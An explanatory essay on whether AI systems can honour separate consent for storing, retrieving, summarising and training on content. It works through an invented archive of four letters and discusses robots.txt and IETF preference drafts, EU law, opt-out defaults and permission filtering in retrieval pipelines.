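# Separate consent for storage, retrieval, summarisation and training: can AI models honour it?

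## Four uses of one item and what each leaves behind

Consent to the use of data in artificial intelligence (AI) is permission for an AI system's operator to do something with a text, picture or recording. It may come from the author, the publisher or a person the material describes. The operator might keep a copy, show the material to people who search for it, have a model summarise it, or train a model on it, which changes the model. People often have reason to allow some of these uses and refuse others. For example, a newspaper may want readers to find its articles through an AI search engine but object to a model being trained on them.

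Here, an *item* is one document, image, recording or message with a permission attached, and a *consent tier* is a level of permission that names the allowed uses. The question is whether operators of AI systems can keep to these tiers, and whether anyone could tell if they didn't.

### Four letters

Suppose a retired schoolteacher deposits four letters with a local history society, which runs an AI assistant over its collection. The society, the teacher and the letters are invented. The teacher attaches a different permission to each letter:

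- Letter A is for storage only. The society may keep a copy, or data from which it could rebuild one.
- Letter B is for storage and retrieval. The society's software may also find the letter in response to a query and show it, quote it or link to it.
- Letter C is for summarisation as well. The society may give the letter to a model as input, so that the model writes new text based on it.
- Letter D is for all of these and for training. The society may use it to change a model.

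The border between B and C matters because much of what looks like search now falls under C. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, which companies also call grounding, software fetches items when someone asks a question and places them in the model's input, and the model composes an answer from them. If a visitor asks when the flood reached the mill, and the assistant answers in its own words from letter B, the society has gone beyond the teacher's permission and should have shown the visitor the letter instead.

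Each tier in this archive adds one use to the tier before it, but tiers don't have to be cumulative. An early draft vocabulary from W3C, the web's main standards body, includes an example of a dataset that may be used for AI training for research and development but not for a separate use, "AI augmentation".

### What training changes

A language model is a very long calculation. The software takes in text as numbers and combines these with billions of other numbers, called *weights*, to produce a probability for every word that might come next. The weights determine what the model outputs, and they start out random, so an untrained model produces gibberish.

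To train a model, developers hide part of an item, have the model predict it, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure for brain recordings. Developers mask a short stretch of the signal, and the model predicts it from what came before and after. They repeat this tens of thousands of times, without labels describing what the recording shows. With text, the hidden part is usually the next word.

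Say letter D contains the sentence "The flood reached the mill on Tuesday", and the model, given the first four words, assigns "mill" a probability of 2 per cent. The software converts this into a penalty, the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. Here it comes to 3.91; it would be zero if the model had been certain of the right word. Next the software works out, for each weight, how the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. This gives one slope per weight. Then it moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

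new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

The developers choose the learning rate, a small number, perhaps 0.0001. After the step, "mill" might have a probability of 2.1 per cent in that position, and the loss would be 3.86. In practice, the software averages the slopes over a batch of many items before changing the weights, so each update combines D's effect with that of every other text in the batch. The next step starts from the updated weights.

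When the software summarises letter C, it runs the same calculation forwards and stops, without computing a loss or slopes. C's words shape the summary because they are converted to numbers that go through the calculation. The weights are exactly the same afterwards, so the model has no trace of C in a new session unless the software supplies the letter again.

### The traces

| Use | What it leaves | Where the trace lies | How to delete it |
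|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file and its backups | The operator's disks | Erase the file and each backup |
| Retrieval | An index entry: the letter's words, or a row of numbers representing its content | The search index | Erase the entry |
| Summarisation | A saved summary, and often a log of the input | Databases, logs, readers' own files | Erase each copy the operator can reach |
| Training | A small change spread over billions of weights, besides the file in the training set | The model and every copy of it | Erase the file; the change to the weights has no separate location |

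Deleting files, index entries and summaries is routine work, though it can be awkward. An index that holds every word of letter B in order is a second copy of B, so an operator who deletes the file but forgets the index is still storing the letter. The society cannot delete a summary of C that a visitor has emailed to a cousin.

If the society rents its model from an outside company, C is sent to that company every time somebody asks for a summary. Under the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), researchers who put controlled-access genomic data into a public AI tool through a prompt violate the agreement under which they received the data, even if the model's weights don't change.

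Letter D is the hard case. The society can delete D's file from the training set, but D's effect on the weights remains, mixed with the effects of other items, and every later training step has built on it. To remove that effect exactly, the society would need to know what the weights would have been without D, and the straightforward way to find out is to retrain the model from the start without it. Researchers working on *unlearning* look for methods that take less computation. How much of D anyone could recover from the weights is a separate question, known as *memorisation*.

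NIH is cautious about such traces. It classes generative models developed from controlled-access data, including their parameters, as "Data Derivatives". Approved researchers may still build these models with NIH's approval, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may not keep them after the project closes. NIH describes these rules as interim, and its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked researchers how to prevent such data from leaking. For now, the rules remove the trace by requiring researchers to delete the whole model. That is tolerable at the end of a research project, but it is hard to imagine a company deleting a commercial model because one letter-writer had changed her mind.

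### Where permission by use comes from

Biobanks had a version of the teacher's problem long before language models. They store blood, tissue and health records for studies not yet planned. Asking every donor about every study protects the donor's choice, but it is slow and expensive, and donors who receive too many requests start agreeing out of habit. Asking once for everything is cheaper, but donors then know little about what they have agreed to. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, describe *tiered consent* as a compromise in which donors set the breadth of their permission by answering several questions, such as which diseases researchers may study and whether they may share the data with other institutions. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* gives the example of a donor who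 allows all future cancer research and nothing else.

A donor's choice has little effect if the biobank loses track of it. *Developing a Simplified Consent Form for Biobanking* already noted that such choices need a robust system to follow them, and Wiertz and Boldt identify storing each donor's consent with the sample as a particular problem of the tiered model.

Genomics researchers responded by turning permissions into codes that software could match. In 2016 Dyke and colleagues proposed the "Consent Codes", 19 labels for the permitted uses of a dataset. According to *Getting your DUCs in a row*, these became the basis of a more formal vocabulary, the Data Use Ontology. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) sets out its 25 terms. Some are permissions, such as "disease specific research", and the rest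 are modifiers, which add a requirement or a prohibition. The terms form a hierarchy, so a search for data open to research on one disease also finds datasets open to medical research in general.

Part of the motive was that committees interpreted the same words differently. Some took a ban on "commercial use" to exclude companies, while others took it to exclude commercial purposes, whoever pursued them. A fixed vocabulary helps with this, and a small one seems to cover most consent terms. Lawson and colleagues report that the ontology matched about 96 per cent of the terms in the datasets examined. Their headline figure of over 200,000 labelled datasets overstates adoption, because one Japanese biobank network accounts for 203,900 of them by counting every sample as a dataset. The other custodians in the February 2021 count had about 2,500 between them.

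These codes mostly describe the purpose of the research, whereas the teacher's tiers describe what a machine does with the letter. Also, a committee decides who can use the data in a controlled genomic archive, but no committee does this for a letter on a public web page.

European data protection law contains the general form of the idea, called *purpose limitation*. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in a way incompatible with them. Where an organisation relies on consent, the consent covers one or more specific purposes, and the organisation must be able to demonstrate that it had that consent. The person can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, but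 withdrawal does not make the earlier processing unlawful.

But consent is only one of six legal grounds in the GDPR. Another is the organisation's "legitimate interests", where the person's own interests and rights do not override them, and AI developers often rely on it for training. EU member states' governments want to write that practice into law. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026 would expressly allow the processing of personal data on this ground, without consent, to develop and run AI. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the relevant passages more mildly, as clarifications of the lawful ground together with a need for safeguards. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027. If the governments' text becomes law, people could not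 count on keeping a letter out of training just because they had never agreed to it.

### Can anyone take back consent to training?

Even freely given consent to training may be defective. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that ordinary consent works because it has limits. For example, a patient agrees to a particular operation, with known risks, and can change their mind beforehand. Training lacks these limits in two ways that matter for letter D.

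The first problem is scope. A voice actor agrees to recordings for audiobook narration, and the model trained on them can then produce that voice endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. Nobody could have listed all the possible outputs on the consent form, so it is doubtful that the actor's agreement was informed. The second problem is time. The data still influences the model's weights after the actor withdraws. Developers keep modifying the model, which carries that influence into versions the actor never heard of, and the model's outputs become training material for other models. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that nobody can meaningfully withdraw consent to training without complete retraining, and they suspect that some effects would remain even then. They add that consent can work against the person who gives it, since the resulting system may later affect how others see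 them or which options they have.

The point about persistence is strong because it follows from how a training step works. The suspicion about retraining seems overstated. A model trained from scratch without D, copies of D or text that the old model wrote has no source from which to learn D. Retraining this way is difficult because it is expensive and all the copies must be found.

The biobank tradition offers a reply. The open-endedness that Pistilli and Trevelin describe belongs mainly to training, but an all-or-nothing consent form extends it to the other uses, because a teacher who wants people to find her letters must also accept a model trained on them. Separate permissions let her refuse training, which she cannot reverse, and still allow the uses she can. The people whose brain recordings Hanley and colleagues discuss had no such option. Clinics and laboratories collected some of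 that data decades ago for research of limited scope, and developers now repurpose it for open-ended training. Pistilli and Trevelin consider more granular consent a step forward, but hold that the underlying limits remain a problem for it.

They are right about that for training. A narrow permission, say to train one spelling corrector, binds the society, but somebody else can still copy the resulting weights and adapt them for another purpose. So the reply restores control over storage, retrieval and summarisation, but for training it offers a better-informed choice at the outset and little control afterwards.

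Separate consent also depends on clear boundaries between the uses. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* objects to tiers that separate public from private research, because so much public research involves private partners. The archive could face a similar problem. Suppose the society saves its summaries of letter C, and a year later a contractor trains a model on them. The teacher would probably feel cheated, even though nobody has trained on C itself. But she may have no clear ground for complaint unless her permission covers text derived from the letter, as NIH's rules cover models derived from genomic data.

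### What "honour" can mean

Most plainly, honouring the teacher's refusal to have C used in training means that the society and its contractors never put the letter into a training run. She may also want no model to reveal what C contains. An operator can meet the condition on conduct and fail the one on outputs, or the reverse. If her niece posted a copy of C on a family-history website and a company's crawler collected it, a model might reproduce the letter even though the society had done nothing wrong. An operator could also train on C against her wishes, and the model might never produce a recognisable line of it.

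An operator may also obey and be unable to prove it to someone outside, such as the teacher, her lawyer or a regulator. A signed form can show that the teacher agreed to the use of D, but to show that nobody used C, the society would need a complete account of what went into the model, and the teacher would need some reason to believe it.

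## How permission for each use is stated and attached

The teacher can write her permissions on a paper form, but a crawler, a program that collects web pages for a search engine or an AI company, won't read it. If the history society puts her letters on its website, it has to restate the permissions in a format that software can read and attach each one to the right letter. There are many ways to do this, and IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by the news industry's technical standards body, counts at least ten just for refusing AI training.

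### robots.txt

Most refusals sit in robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on a website. The operator writes it in groups. Each group starts with a User-Agent line, which names a crawler, or has an asterisk for every crawler without a group of its own. Allow and Disallow lines for parts of the site follow. The society might write:

```
User-Agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /letters/

User-Agent: *
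Allow: /
```

A site operator can use a robots.txt file to ask GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training material, to stay out of the letters folder, while allowing all other crawlers to fetch everything. When two rules match the same page, the one with the longer path applies, so an operator can close a folder and still open one page inside it.

These lines cover crawling and not what anyone does with the content afterwards, as Google itself said in a video in October 2026, which Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Illyes*. Site operators can still allow one use and refuse another where a company runs a separate crawler for each. OpenAI uses OAI-SearchBot for search, and Anthropic has ClaudeBot for training and Claude-SearchBot for search. Among the roughly 500 publishers that IPTC checked, 38.1 per cent block GPTBot but only 20.0 per cent block OAI-SearchBot, and the figures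 for Anthropic's pair are 37.5 and 19.3 per cent. So a good many publishers do want to treat search and training differently, but they have to know every crawler's name, and IPTC tracks 63 of them.

### Three categories and three values

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group that is trying to name the uses directly. Its draft vocabulary is the work of Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*. Version 08 dates from September 2026 and was still the posted version in late November. It has three categories:

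- *AI Training* means using an item to modify the learned parameters, or weights, of a generative model. Training a model that performs only non-generative tasks, such as classification, doesn't count.
- *AI Use* means giving an item to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied the item directly.
- *Search* means using an item in an application whose main purpose is to select items and direct people to them. Each result must link to the original location, and any excerpt must help people judge whether the result is relevant. Summaries are excluded.

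For each category, the operator can write `y` or `n`, which software reads as "allowed" or "disallowed". If the operator writes nothing, the value is "unknown". Keller and Thomson take no position on what an AI company should do when the value is unknown.

A companion draft, Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, provides the attachment. The operator adds a Content-Usage line to robots.txt, or sends the same statement in the header that accompanies a page when a crawler fetches it. For letter C, which the teacher opened to summarisation but not to training, the line would be:

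```
Content-Usage: /letters/c.html search=y, ai-use=y, train-ai=n
```

A crawler may meet several statements about one item. Suppose the society's robots.txt allows training on letter D, while a note inside the file refuses it. Under Keller and Thomson's rule, one refusal is enough to make the use disallowed. If nobody refuses and somebody allows, the use is allowed; otherwise it stays unknown. The most restrictive statement therefore wins, although a licence or other agreement can override it. (For fetching, robots.txt resolves a tie the other way, in favour of the crawler.)

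The teacher's four permissions translate like this:

| Letter | The teacher allows | Closest statement | What the statement misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Storage | `search=n, ai-use=n, train-ai=n` | Whether anyone may keep a copy |
| B | Storage, retrieval | `search=y, ai-use=n, train-ai=n` | Quotation by an AI assistant; her refusal of training for search |
| C | Storage, retrieval, summarisation | `search=y, ai-use=y, train-ai=n` | Her refusal of training for search |
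| D | All four uses | `search=y, ai-use=y, train-ai=y` | Storage, though the other uses imply it |

The vocabulary has no category for storage. A company could respect all three refusals for letter A and still keep the copy it had fetched. The society can block crawling of A, and should do so if nobody else is to hold the letter. But if the teacher wanted an outside archive to preserve A and do nothing else with it, she could not express that in the vocabulary.

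Letter B raises a different problem because the teacher allowed word-for-word quotation but refused paraphrase, and the AI Use category covers both. If a visitor asks a general-purpose assistant about the flood and its model looks up the letter, she can't permit the model to quote a paragraph without also permitting it to paraphrase. A finer category seems feasible, because anyone can compare the answer with the letter and see whether the model copied or rephrased.

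Search overrides the other two categories, so `search=y, train-ai=n` still lets a search company train models on B, provided that it uses the models and their outputs only within search. Search engines rank pages with trained models, so without this exception a site that refused training might have to leave search altogether. A ranking model also produces an order of results rather than text, so it is unlikely to reproduce B. Still, training on B changes the model's weights, which is what the teacher refused. `train-ai=n` also doesn't cover non-generative models outside search, so a company could train a spam filter on the letter without going against the stated preference.

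If a visitor pastes the letter (B) into a chatbot and asks for a summary, no category applies, because the visitor supplied the letter. The working group has not yet decided whether pasting a link counts as supplying the letter.

All of this may change, and the draft carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) describes the definition of training as close to settled and the definition of search as mostly agreed for now. Cooper says the group is still arguing about AI Use, the category that letters B and C depend on.

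### Content Signals and the shared token

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, introduced Content Signals in 2025, before the IETF had finished its work. Content Signals is a robots.txt line with three settings of its own: `search`, `ai-input` and `ai-train`. The `ai-input` setting corresponds roughly to AI Use. The line for Letter C would be `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=yes, ai-train=no`.

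Any new kind of line has the drawback that existing software may skip it. Google's parser, for example, drops lines it does not recognise. On 30 October 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed a way around this that needs no new kind of line. The operator writes an ordinary group but puts a purpose where the crawler's name would go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces Kelley's example:

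```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

With these lines, a site refuses AI training on everything except its press kit. "Disallow" means something different here than elsewhere in the file, since a crawler that respects the group may still fetch the pages. The society could use the same form to disallow `/letters/` and allow `/letters/d.html`. That would separate D from the other letters, but it could not express the differences between A, B and C.

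Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that an asterisk group never matches the token. A site that told all crawlers years ago to stay away from everything has therefore stated no training preference under Kelley's scheme. This is defensible, because the operator may have closed the site to spare its server, without thinking about AI. But an owner who believes she has already refused everything has not refused training through this signal.

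Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support on the day Kelley submitted the draft, and Kelley told the working group that Anthropic had started building it. The four companies will not all interpret the refusal in the same way.

| Company | Start | What a refusal through the token will cover | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Everything under Google-Extended, unless the site has its own rule for that | Refused too, in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI |
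| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training | Separate setting, allowed by default |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" | Existing crawler rules still apply |
| Anthropic | No date given | Training, as in Kelley's draft | No new setting announced |

Operators can already put the name Google-Extended in robots.txt. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, says it governs both the training of Google's Gemini models and grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. In a post quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, Google confirms that it will treat the token as a refusal of Google-Extended. So if the society refuses training on C, Gemini Apps will stop summarising C as well. A site can explicitly allow Google-Extended and stay eligible for grounding, but Sasson finds no way in Google's documentation to keep grounding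 and refuse training, which is the combination the teacher's permission for C specifies.

The AI answers inside Google Search have a separate control. According to PPC Land, owners can use Search Console, Google's dashboard for websites, to include a whole web property in these answers or exclude it, and inclusion is the default. The token doesn't affect ordinary search listings at either Google or Microsoft.

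Microsoft's controls come closer to the teacher's tiers. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a publisher who keeps articles out of training while Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, still cites them. Site operators will be able to set both preferences for each page. A middle setting allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in Web IQ, the grounding service it sells to other businesses. The Web IQ contract also defines grounding as temporary use of content for a single query and excludes training.

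At Microsoft, a page-level training preference will override robots.txt, so a page marked "allow" on a site that refuses training would count as allowed. Under the IETF draft, the refusal would take precedence. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will also stop honouring NoArchive and NoCache, two older tags that publishers have used to keep pages out of training and grounding. Pages with no new preference by then will default to allowing grounding, though sites that still use the tags can set a temporary preference, which expires on 30 September 2027. Sasson warns that once Microsoft detects either new preference anywhere on a site, it will disregard the old tags on the whole site. An owner who updates one page and forgets the rest could therefore withdraw the refusal on those other pages.

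OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* does not specify what "foundational" excludes. It does not mention fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of items and also changes its weights.

Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, objects that the token covers only training. Google and Microsoft together hold almost the entire web search market, and the working group already had a provisional definition of search, so the two companies could have made it simple to declare "search: yes; AI training: no". Cooper adds that the industry has shifted its attention from training to how models use content when they answer. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, although adoption by four large companies may make that irrelevant.

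The objection seems right, and it is stronger in the teacher's case. A single training switch covers the use she could never reverse, so it should come first if only one switch can be built. But three of her four letters differ only in uses the token doesn't cover.

### Messages typed into a chatbot

A conversation with a chatbot has no robots.txt, so its owner depends on an account setting to state permission. When OpenAI first let ChatGPT users refuse training on their chats, in April 2023, the same switch turned off their chat history, so anyone who wanted to keep past conversations visible had to accept training. OpenAI later separated the two settings. Anthropic tied training to longer storage in August 2025, when it began asking users of its consumer products for permission to train on their chats. It would keep the data of those who agreed for up to five years, and otherwise for 30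 days.

### What gives a refusal legal force in Europe

The IETF drafts only provide a way to state preferences. Keller and Thomson state that a company that receives a preference can choose whether to follow it. In the European Union, two rules give some refusals legal effect.

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Directive on copyright in the Digital Single Market lets anyone, including a commercial AI developer, copy works to which they have lawful access for text and data mining (automated analysis). The exception does not apply if the rightholder has "expressly reserved" that use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for content online. Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. A voluntary code of practice under the Act recognises robots.txt as one way to express them.

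Under Article 4, the developer may copy unless told not to, whereas the teacher's form allows only the uses she has ticked. The right to opt out also belongs to the copyright holder, and it covers mining as a whole, with no separate options for search, summarisation and training.

The law is unsettled on which signals count. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compares five national versions of the rule. German law recognises a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law requires no particular form. The European Commission began consulting on a list of accepted protocols in December 2025 but had not published one by October 2026.

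Courts also differ on robots.txt. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted it as a machine-readable objection in a case about search indexing. The District Court of Amsterdam found a robots.txt insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. If other courts follow Amsterdam, many existing refusals would be weak, because 20 to 42 per cent of the sites that opt out by naming crawlers, depending on the country, name only one company's. A signal that names a purpose, such as Kelley's token, would avoid that weakness. A Hungarian court has also asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Article 4 applies to training language models at all, and that case was still pending in October.

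### Who sets the signal

European law assumes that a reservation is the rightholder's decision. Lawenda investigated who actually writes it, starting with every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl recorded from July to September 2026, plus some older records for Poland. Common Crawl is a public archive of the web and a main source of AI training text. Lawenda's crawler visited all of these domains in October, and 3,445,751 sites responded.

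For each site, Lawenda collected robots.txt, the home page's headers and tags, and a few other files that can contain a preference. A site counted as opting out if, for example, its robots.txt closed the whole site to a named generative AI crawler or contained `ai-train=no`. Lawenda then compared each robots.txt with the templates that shop builders and hosting companies supply, to separate settings that came from a template from files that someone had written for one site.

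Few sites opt out. The total is 45,837, and the rate ranges from 0.70 per cent for German sites to 3.82 per cent for Czech ones. By contrast, about half of the news publishers in IPTC's tracker block at least one AI crawler. Platform and hosting defaults account for 15 to 20 per cent of the opt-outs Lawenda found in Poland, Hungary and Germany, 71 per cent in Slovakia and 78 per cent in the Czech Republic.

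The Czech and Slovak figures come almost entirely from one company. Shoptet, which hosts online shops, preselects a setting that allows search, refuses training and leaves AI answers unset. Archived copies of 25 shops' files show that 23 gained this setting between their August and September 2026 captures, which suggests that Shoptet switched it on everywhere at once. Lawenda calculates that without this default the Czech rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 per cent.

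Site owners mostly keep the default setting for AI crawlers. Some 60 to 67 per cent of Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops on Shoptet refuse these crawlers, as do 95 per cent of shops on IdoSell, a Polish platform that blocks them unless the merchant chooses otherwise. Where owners have to switch the refusal on themselves, it appears on only 0.19 per cent of sites at Squarespace, a website builder, and at most 2.1 per cent of those behind Cloudflare.

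The highest percentages probably overstate the role of defaults. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so its records omit most sites that block its crawler, and the owners of those sites often made some effort to opt out. Lawenda checked this with 10,000 domains drawn at random from the Slovak national registry. In that sample, 4.30 per cent of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94 per cent on the Common Crawl list. Defaults made up 30 per cent of the opt-outs in the sample, compared with 71 per cent on the list. No such sample exists for the other four countries.

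### Is a default consent?

Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that an intermediary sets on its users' behalf. Whether such a signal counts as the rightholder's own decision is legally open. The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg has attributed an image agency's reservation to the photographer, but that agency held a licence from the photographer. A shop platform may have only a hosting contract with a merchant, and it is hard to argue that a merchant who never opened the settings page has "expressly" reserved anything.

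The case for respecting the default anyway is that ignoring it only replaces the platform's default with the law's, which is permission and which the merchant didn't choose either. Wrongly skipping a shop's pages is also easier to correct than wrongly training on them. A developer who skips them can train on them later, once the owner has changed the setting, but one who trains on them can't easily undo it. On this reasoning, a preselected refusal should count as a refusal until the owner says otherwise, while a preselected permission is much weaker evidence of what the owner wants. Similarly, under European data protection law, a pre-ticked box does not count as consent to the use of personal data.

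However, some merchants would like AI models to know about their products, and a platform that refuses on their behalf may never tell them. One alternative Lawenda suggests is to ask owners when they first set up the site, as Cloudflare has done for new domains since July 2025. Their answer would be better evidence of a choice than any default.

Even a careful site owner may not be the right person to give permission. The society runs the website and writes its robots.txt, but the letters are the teacher's. Under Illyes and Thomson's scheme, a crawler cannot tell whether the society has passed on her wishes, and Keller and Thomson caution that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from a server.

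### What a copy loses

A robots.txt rule applies to a web address, so it doesn't follow a document that is copied to another site. A crawler that finds the niece's copy of letter C on her family-history website reads her robots.txt, not the society's. If she has written nothing about AI, the value for training changes from "disallowed" to "unknown". The rule that the most restrictive statement takes precedence doesn't help, because the crawler has no reason to connect the copy with the society's page. A preference in a page's header is also lost when someone saves the page and posts it elsewhere.

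Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, a change of preference also doesn't affect copies already collected. The preference that applies to a fetched page is the one in the copy of robots.txt that was current at the time. If the teacher withdraws her permission for D, the change applies to a given crawler only after that crawler has fetched the updated robots.txt and then D again. A company that collected D last year and never returns can keep treating it as open to training without departing from the draft.

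Some signals are stored inside the file and travel with it. IPTC maintains one for photographs, a metadata field that records whether data mining is permitted. C2PA, a standard for signed records of where a file came from, includes another. If a scan of C had a refusal recorded in such a field, the copy on the niece's website would still carry it. The refusal would be lost if someone took a screenshot or if a program re-saved the picture without its metadata, as many do.

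Permission is harder to attach to text. Illyes and Thomson note that each file format needs its own method of embedding it. Plain text has no standard place for metadata, so once the niece types out the letter, her copy won't include the teacher's refusal unless she adds it.

A registry is a database that links a preference to an identifier for the content, so a company could look up the preference for any copy it found. Illyes and Thomson mention the idea without specifying a design. Its usefulness would depend on how the registry identifies copies. An exact digital fingerprint of C stops matching once the niece corrects one spelling mistake, and a looser method would sometimes match somebody else's letter to C.

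Publishers could combine several kinds of signal, but few do. Of the 194 publishers in IPTC's tracker that block GPTBot, only 4 per cent also publish a site-wide file in the TDM Reservation Protocol, a format designed for reserving rights under the European copyright rule. Like robots.txt, that file is separate from the article, so it isn't included when somebody copies the text.

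## Enforcing storage, retrieval and summarisation permissions around the model

Suppose the history society has recorded the teacher's four permissions correctly, and a visitor asks its assistant when the flood reached the mill. Letter B has the best account, which the assistant is allowed to show but not paraphrase. The society's software therefore has to handle B differently from letters C and D at some point before the assistant answers.

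### From the letters to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, software prepares the archive before anyone asks a question. It fetches each letter and splits it into passages, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for example, produces 1,536 numbers per passage. The software saves each embedding in an index, usually with the passage's text and a few labels.

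When the visitor's question arrives, the software turns it into an embedding too and looks for passages with similar embeddings. A common way to measure similarity is to multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. With lists of only two numbers, the question might be (0.6, 0.8), a passage about the flood (0.8, 0.6) and a passage about a school play (1, 0). The flood passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the school play passage scores 0.6 + 0 = 0.6, so the flood passage ranks higher. The software drops any passages that the permissions exclude and places the highest-scoring remaining ones in the model's input. The model writes an answer, and the system logs the exchange.

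| Step | Permission needed | Copy made |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the letter | Storage | A working copy of the text |
| Split it into passages | Retrieval | The same text again, in pieces |
| Compute embeddings | Retrieval | A list of numbers per passage; also the text itself, if an outside company runs the embedding model |
| Index | Retrieval | The lists, usually with the passages beside them |
| Filter by permission | None, since the software reads only labels | None |
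| Rank | Retrieval | A short list of results, which the software may keep for reuse |
| Place in the input | Summarisation | The passage inside the prompt, at the model company if the society rents its model |
| Generate | Summarisation | New text based on the letter |
| Log | Storage of whatever the log contains | The question, the answer and often the passages |

Letter A, which the teacher allowed the society only to store, should stay in the archive and out of the index. Letters C and D can go through every step. Letter B can go as far as ranking, after which the software has to send it to the visitor's screen instead of the model's input. The society therefore needs a ranking step with two outputs, one to the screen and one to the model, whereas a standard system has only the output to the model.

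B does pass through one model, which computes its embedding. That model writes no text and its weights don't change, so this step counts as retrieval under the teacher's terms. But if an outside company runs the model, that company receives B's full text, which the teacher might not expect when giving permission to search.

### Rebuilding text from an embedding

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested an assumption developers often make, that embeddings are safer to store than text because they keep a passage's meaning but lose its wording. The test used vec2text, a method that combines two models. The first is trained on about 8.8 million web passages to guess a text from its embedding. The second computes the embedding of the guess, compares it with the target and revises the guess, up to five times in this study. An attacker needs the stolen embedding and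 access to the model that produced it, which for a commercial model means an ordinary customer account.

Elaasar and Lopes tried to rebuild 800 texts in each of five categories from their embeddings. Each text was between 60 and 80 characters long. With text-embedding-3-small, the method recovered 24.5 per cent of general instructions and 47.4 per cent of health instructions exactly, ignoring capitals and stray spaces. With a model from Mistral, it recovered 18.5 and 31.6 per cent. Short pieces of computer code were harder to recover. The health figure may partly reflect stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", and Elaasar and Lopes warn against applying that figure to clinical notes. In 2023, vec2text in its best setting had recovered 92 per cent of texts of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly.

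Training the two models for text-embedding-3-small took about two and a half days on five graphics cards. An attacker who only wants the gist doesn't need to do this training. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that recovers the key meaning from any text embedding without training a model for it.

The teacher's form defines storage to include keeping data from which someone could rebuild the letter. An embedding of a single sentence can clearly meet that definition. The evidence is thinner for a passage of several hundred words, because the recent test used texts of about a dozen words. Exact recovery is probably much rarer for long passages, since a list of numbers of the same length has to represent far more. Still, the society can't tell in advance which passages an attacker could rebuild, and deleting an embedding takes almost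 no effort, so it seems sensible to treat every embedding as a copy.

This makes little difference to B, C and D while the permissions stand, since the teacher allows the society to store them. It matters when she asks for a letter back. It also matters to a publisher who wants a search company to find and link to an article without keeping a copy. For short texts such as headlines and captions, even an index of embeddings may amount to keeping a copy.

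### Where to check the permission

The society can check permissions before the search, check them after it, or put everything in the model's input and tell the model what it may not use.

The software can check permissions before the search by storing a label with each passage and searching only passages with the right label. The society could also build separate indexes, one for passages that may go to the model (C and D) and one for passages that may only be displayed (B). Operators usually enforce access in these ways, outside the embeddings, though *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) also discusses newer schemes that build the policy into the embeddings. The software can instead check after the search, by searching every passage and dropping the forbidden ones before the model receives them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the easiest arrangement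 to build and the weakest of the three filtering designs it compares, because nothing else keeps a forbidden passage from the model if the filter fails. It recommends a label filter with a second check behind it, and separate indexes for the most sensitive material.

Both kinds of filter give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model. A model computes its answer from its weights, its input and some random numbers. If B isn't in the input and nobody trained the model on B or a copy of it, the model has no access to B's words and can't paraphrase them. That remains true if the society switches to another model or a visitor phrases a request cleverly.

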